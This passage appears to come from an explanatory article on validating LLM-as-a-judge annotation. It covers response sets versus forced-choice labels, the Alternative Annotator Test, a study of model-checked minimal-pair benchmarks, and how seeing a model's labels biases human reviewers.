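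This matters if a platform wants to remove any comment that at least half of readers could reasonably call toxic. Judge A would correctly remove this one and judge B would leave it up. More forced-choice labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because 38% is compatible with infinitely many combinations of θ and F. Guerdan and colleagues prove that a researcher can recover the response sets only if the task includes a rule for doubtful cases, such as a "maybe" option for raters who find both answers reasonable.

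People and models may resolve doubt differently for several reasons. A person may hesitate to accuse a commenter of breaking a rule, as Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, while a model's developers may have trained it to be cautious about toxic language. The study doesn't test these explanations, but it does measure how much models differ from one another, and models that differ can't all match people. In a version with eight models, the researchers estimated how often a model that chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. When the question was whether a summary was fluent, the estimates ranged from about 10% to 53% across models.

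The final version covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The researchers selected judges by various measures of agreement, then checked how well each judge reproduced people's decisions about which outputs to filter, or their estimates of how common a property was. Judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. An earlier version covered eight models. On its toxicity task, which used Civil Comments, the judge that ranked first on forced choice was 30% less consistent with people's filtering decisions than the one that ranked second to last.

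These figures depend on a simulation. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers generated the human response sets. They assumed various rates of hidden doubt, within the range they had measured for models, and assumed that people resolve doubt in the same way on every item in a task. The 31% is therefore a plausible worst case. When they assumed little hidden doubt, the better forced-choice measures did nearly as well as response sets. Rating only about 100 items in both formats was enough to estimate F and recover most of the benefit.

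### Testing whether a model can replace a person

A researcher with good human labels still has to decide how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing a model with the people it would replace. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 150 items.

It sets aside one person at a time. On each item, it counts how many of the remaining people that person agrees with, and how many the model agrees with. The model's advantage, a, is the share of items on which it does at least as well as the person, and the person's advantage, b, is the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. The hypothesis under test is

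a > b − ε

where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the people are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. If a statistical test supports the hypothesis for at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests, the model passes.

Suppose that, on 100 items, the model agrees with the others better than one person does on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The model does at least as well as the person on 80 items, so a is 0.80, and the person does at least as well as the model on 85, so b is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2, the evidence is strong enough for the model to replace that person (p is about 0.007 before the correction). With an allowance of 0.1, it isn't (p is about 0.2). A model can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces. It's easier to pass against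 experts because the allowance is larger for people whose time costs more.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight of them. With four examples in the prompt, two models passed on a ninth, but none passed when comparing pairs of chatbot conversations. The models were from 2024, so the pass rates are dated, but the variation within tasks is still informative. When rating images of skin lesions, models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. When rating emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine qualities.

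Passing the test doesn't mean that a model's labels are accurate. On a task about how two words are related, GPT-4o passed even though it matched the most common human label only 38% of the time. Two people agreed only 33% of the time, so a person was easy to replace. Like the scoring method that Resnick and colleagues recommend, the test compares the model with individual people and measures how well it agrees with them.

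Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model for choosing between categories always gives the majority label. A model therefore gets a perfect score by copying any bias the raters share. In the earlier example, every rater called long answers to programming questions helpful and short ones unhelpful, which was wrong for 30 of the 100 answers. A model that counted words would get the perfect score, an advantage of 1. A model that correctly identified every helpful answer would fail, because it would agree with the raters on only 70 answers, while each rater agreed with the others on all 100. Calderon and colleagues also describe a variant that compares the model with a single expert, which would help here if the expert had run the code.

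The original test works best when the same people label every item, which isn't the case in many datasets. *AltRA-Test* (2026) doesn't need the same people throughout. It takes several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement among the labels falls by more than a set margin. Models passed in about half of the trials on real data. This version also rewards a model for reproducing what the labelers agree on, including their shared mistakes.

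### Finding the items that people reject

A model can match the majority closely and still fail at the task the researcher needs it for. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied test items made of two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. The item's author labels one sentence as acceptable, and human judges check the label by choosing the more natural sentence. The check is meant to find pairs whose labels the judges don't support, meaning that at most half choose the intended sentence. With about 20 judges per pair, this happened on 19 of 348 English pairs.

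Three models chose between the same sentences. The researchers scored them, and panels of one, three and five people, against the remaining judges.

| Who checked the English pairs | Agreement with the human majority | Share of rejected pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Individual models | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% |
| Majority of three models | 94.9% | 11% |

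The models agreed with the human majority more often than a panel of five people did, but they found far fewer of the rejected pairs than one person did. Both results are possible because the human majority approved nearly all the pairs. A rater who approved every pair would agree with the majority about 95% of the time and find none of the rejected pairs.

Having the models rate each sentence separately found more of the rejected pairs but produced many more false alarms. On F1, which takes both into account, the best method scored 0.25, compared with 0.24 for one person and 0.33 for three. With only 19 rejected pairs, however, the gap between the best method and three people could be due to chance, so the preregistered test gave only weak support for it. On 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, the models found 38% to 46% of the rejected pairs and agreed with the majority less often than five people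 did. No method was equivalent to more than one judge on either set of pairs.

The evidence about which good pairs the models flagged is stronger. Tang and Qu tested ten other language models on the English and French pairs. Among pairs that people supported, these models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those the main checking model had flagged. In one French pair, the sentences differ only in whether they use "copinages" or the English borrowing "plugs". The author intended "copinages" to be preferred, and 92% of the native judges chose it. But six of the seven model-based checks flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models preferred the sentence with "copinages".

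Deleting every pair the main checking model flagged raised the tested models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random. A repeat of the study in Dutch, with the method fixed in advance, found an increase of 1.6 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but deleting flagged pairs made all of them look closer to mastering the language than they were, because the checking model and the tested models tend to be wrong about the same sentences. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them.

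### People who check a model's labels

Having people check a model's labels is a safeguard only if they judge the items for themselves. If they tend to accept plausible labels, as the review by Munir and colleagues found, their votes are not independent of the model or of one another.

Suppose a model and five people are each right on 80% of yes–no questions, with independent errors. Each person sees the model's answer first, accepts it without thinking on a random half of the questions, and judges the rest alone.

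| | People label alone | People see the model's label first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each person | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two people | 68% | 76% |
| Accuracy of the majority of five | 94% | 86% |
| Agreement between the majority and the model | 77% | 93% |

The majority is wrong more than twice as often as before, mainly because it now approves most of the model's mistakes. The usual checks would not reveal this, because each person is as accurate as before, people agree more with one another, and the model seems to match the human majority almost perfectly.

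When Tang and Qu showed models the author's label and asked whether most native speakers would agree, the models found 28% to 40% of the rejected English pairs. They found more than when they chose a sentence themselves, but they also raised more false alarms. The new prompt both revealed the label and asked a different question, so the result can't show which change mattered. It also doesn't show how people would respond.

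A researcher can measure how much a model's labels influence human reviewers by hiding the labels from a random half of them. If the reviewers who see the labels match the model much more often than those who don't, only the second group's labels are a fair test of the model. Planting some wrong labels would also show how many of the model's mistakes reviewers miss.
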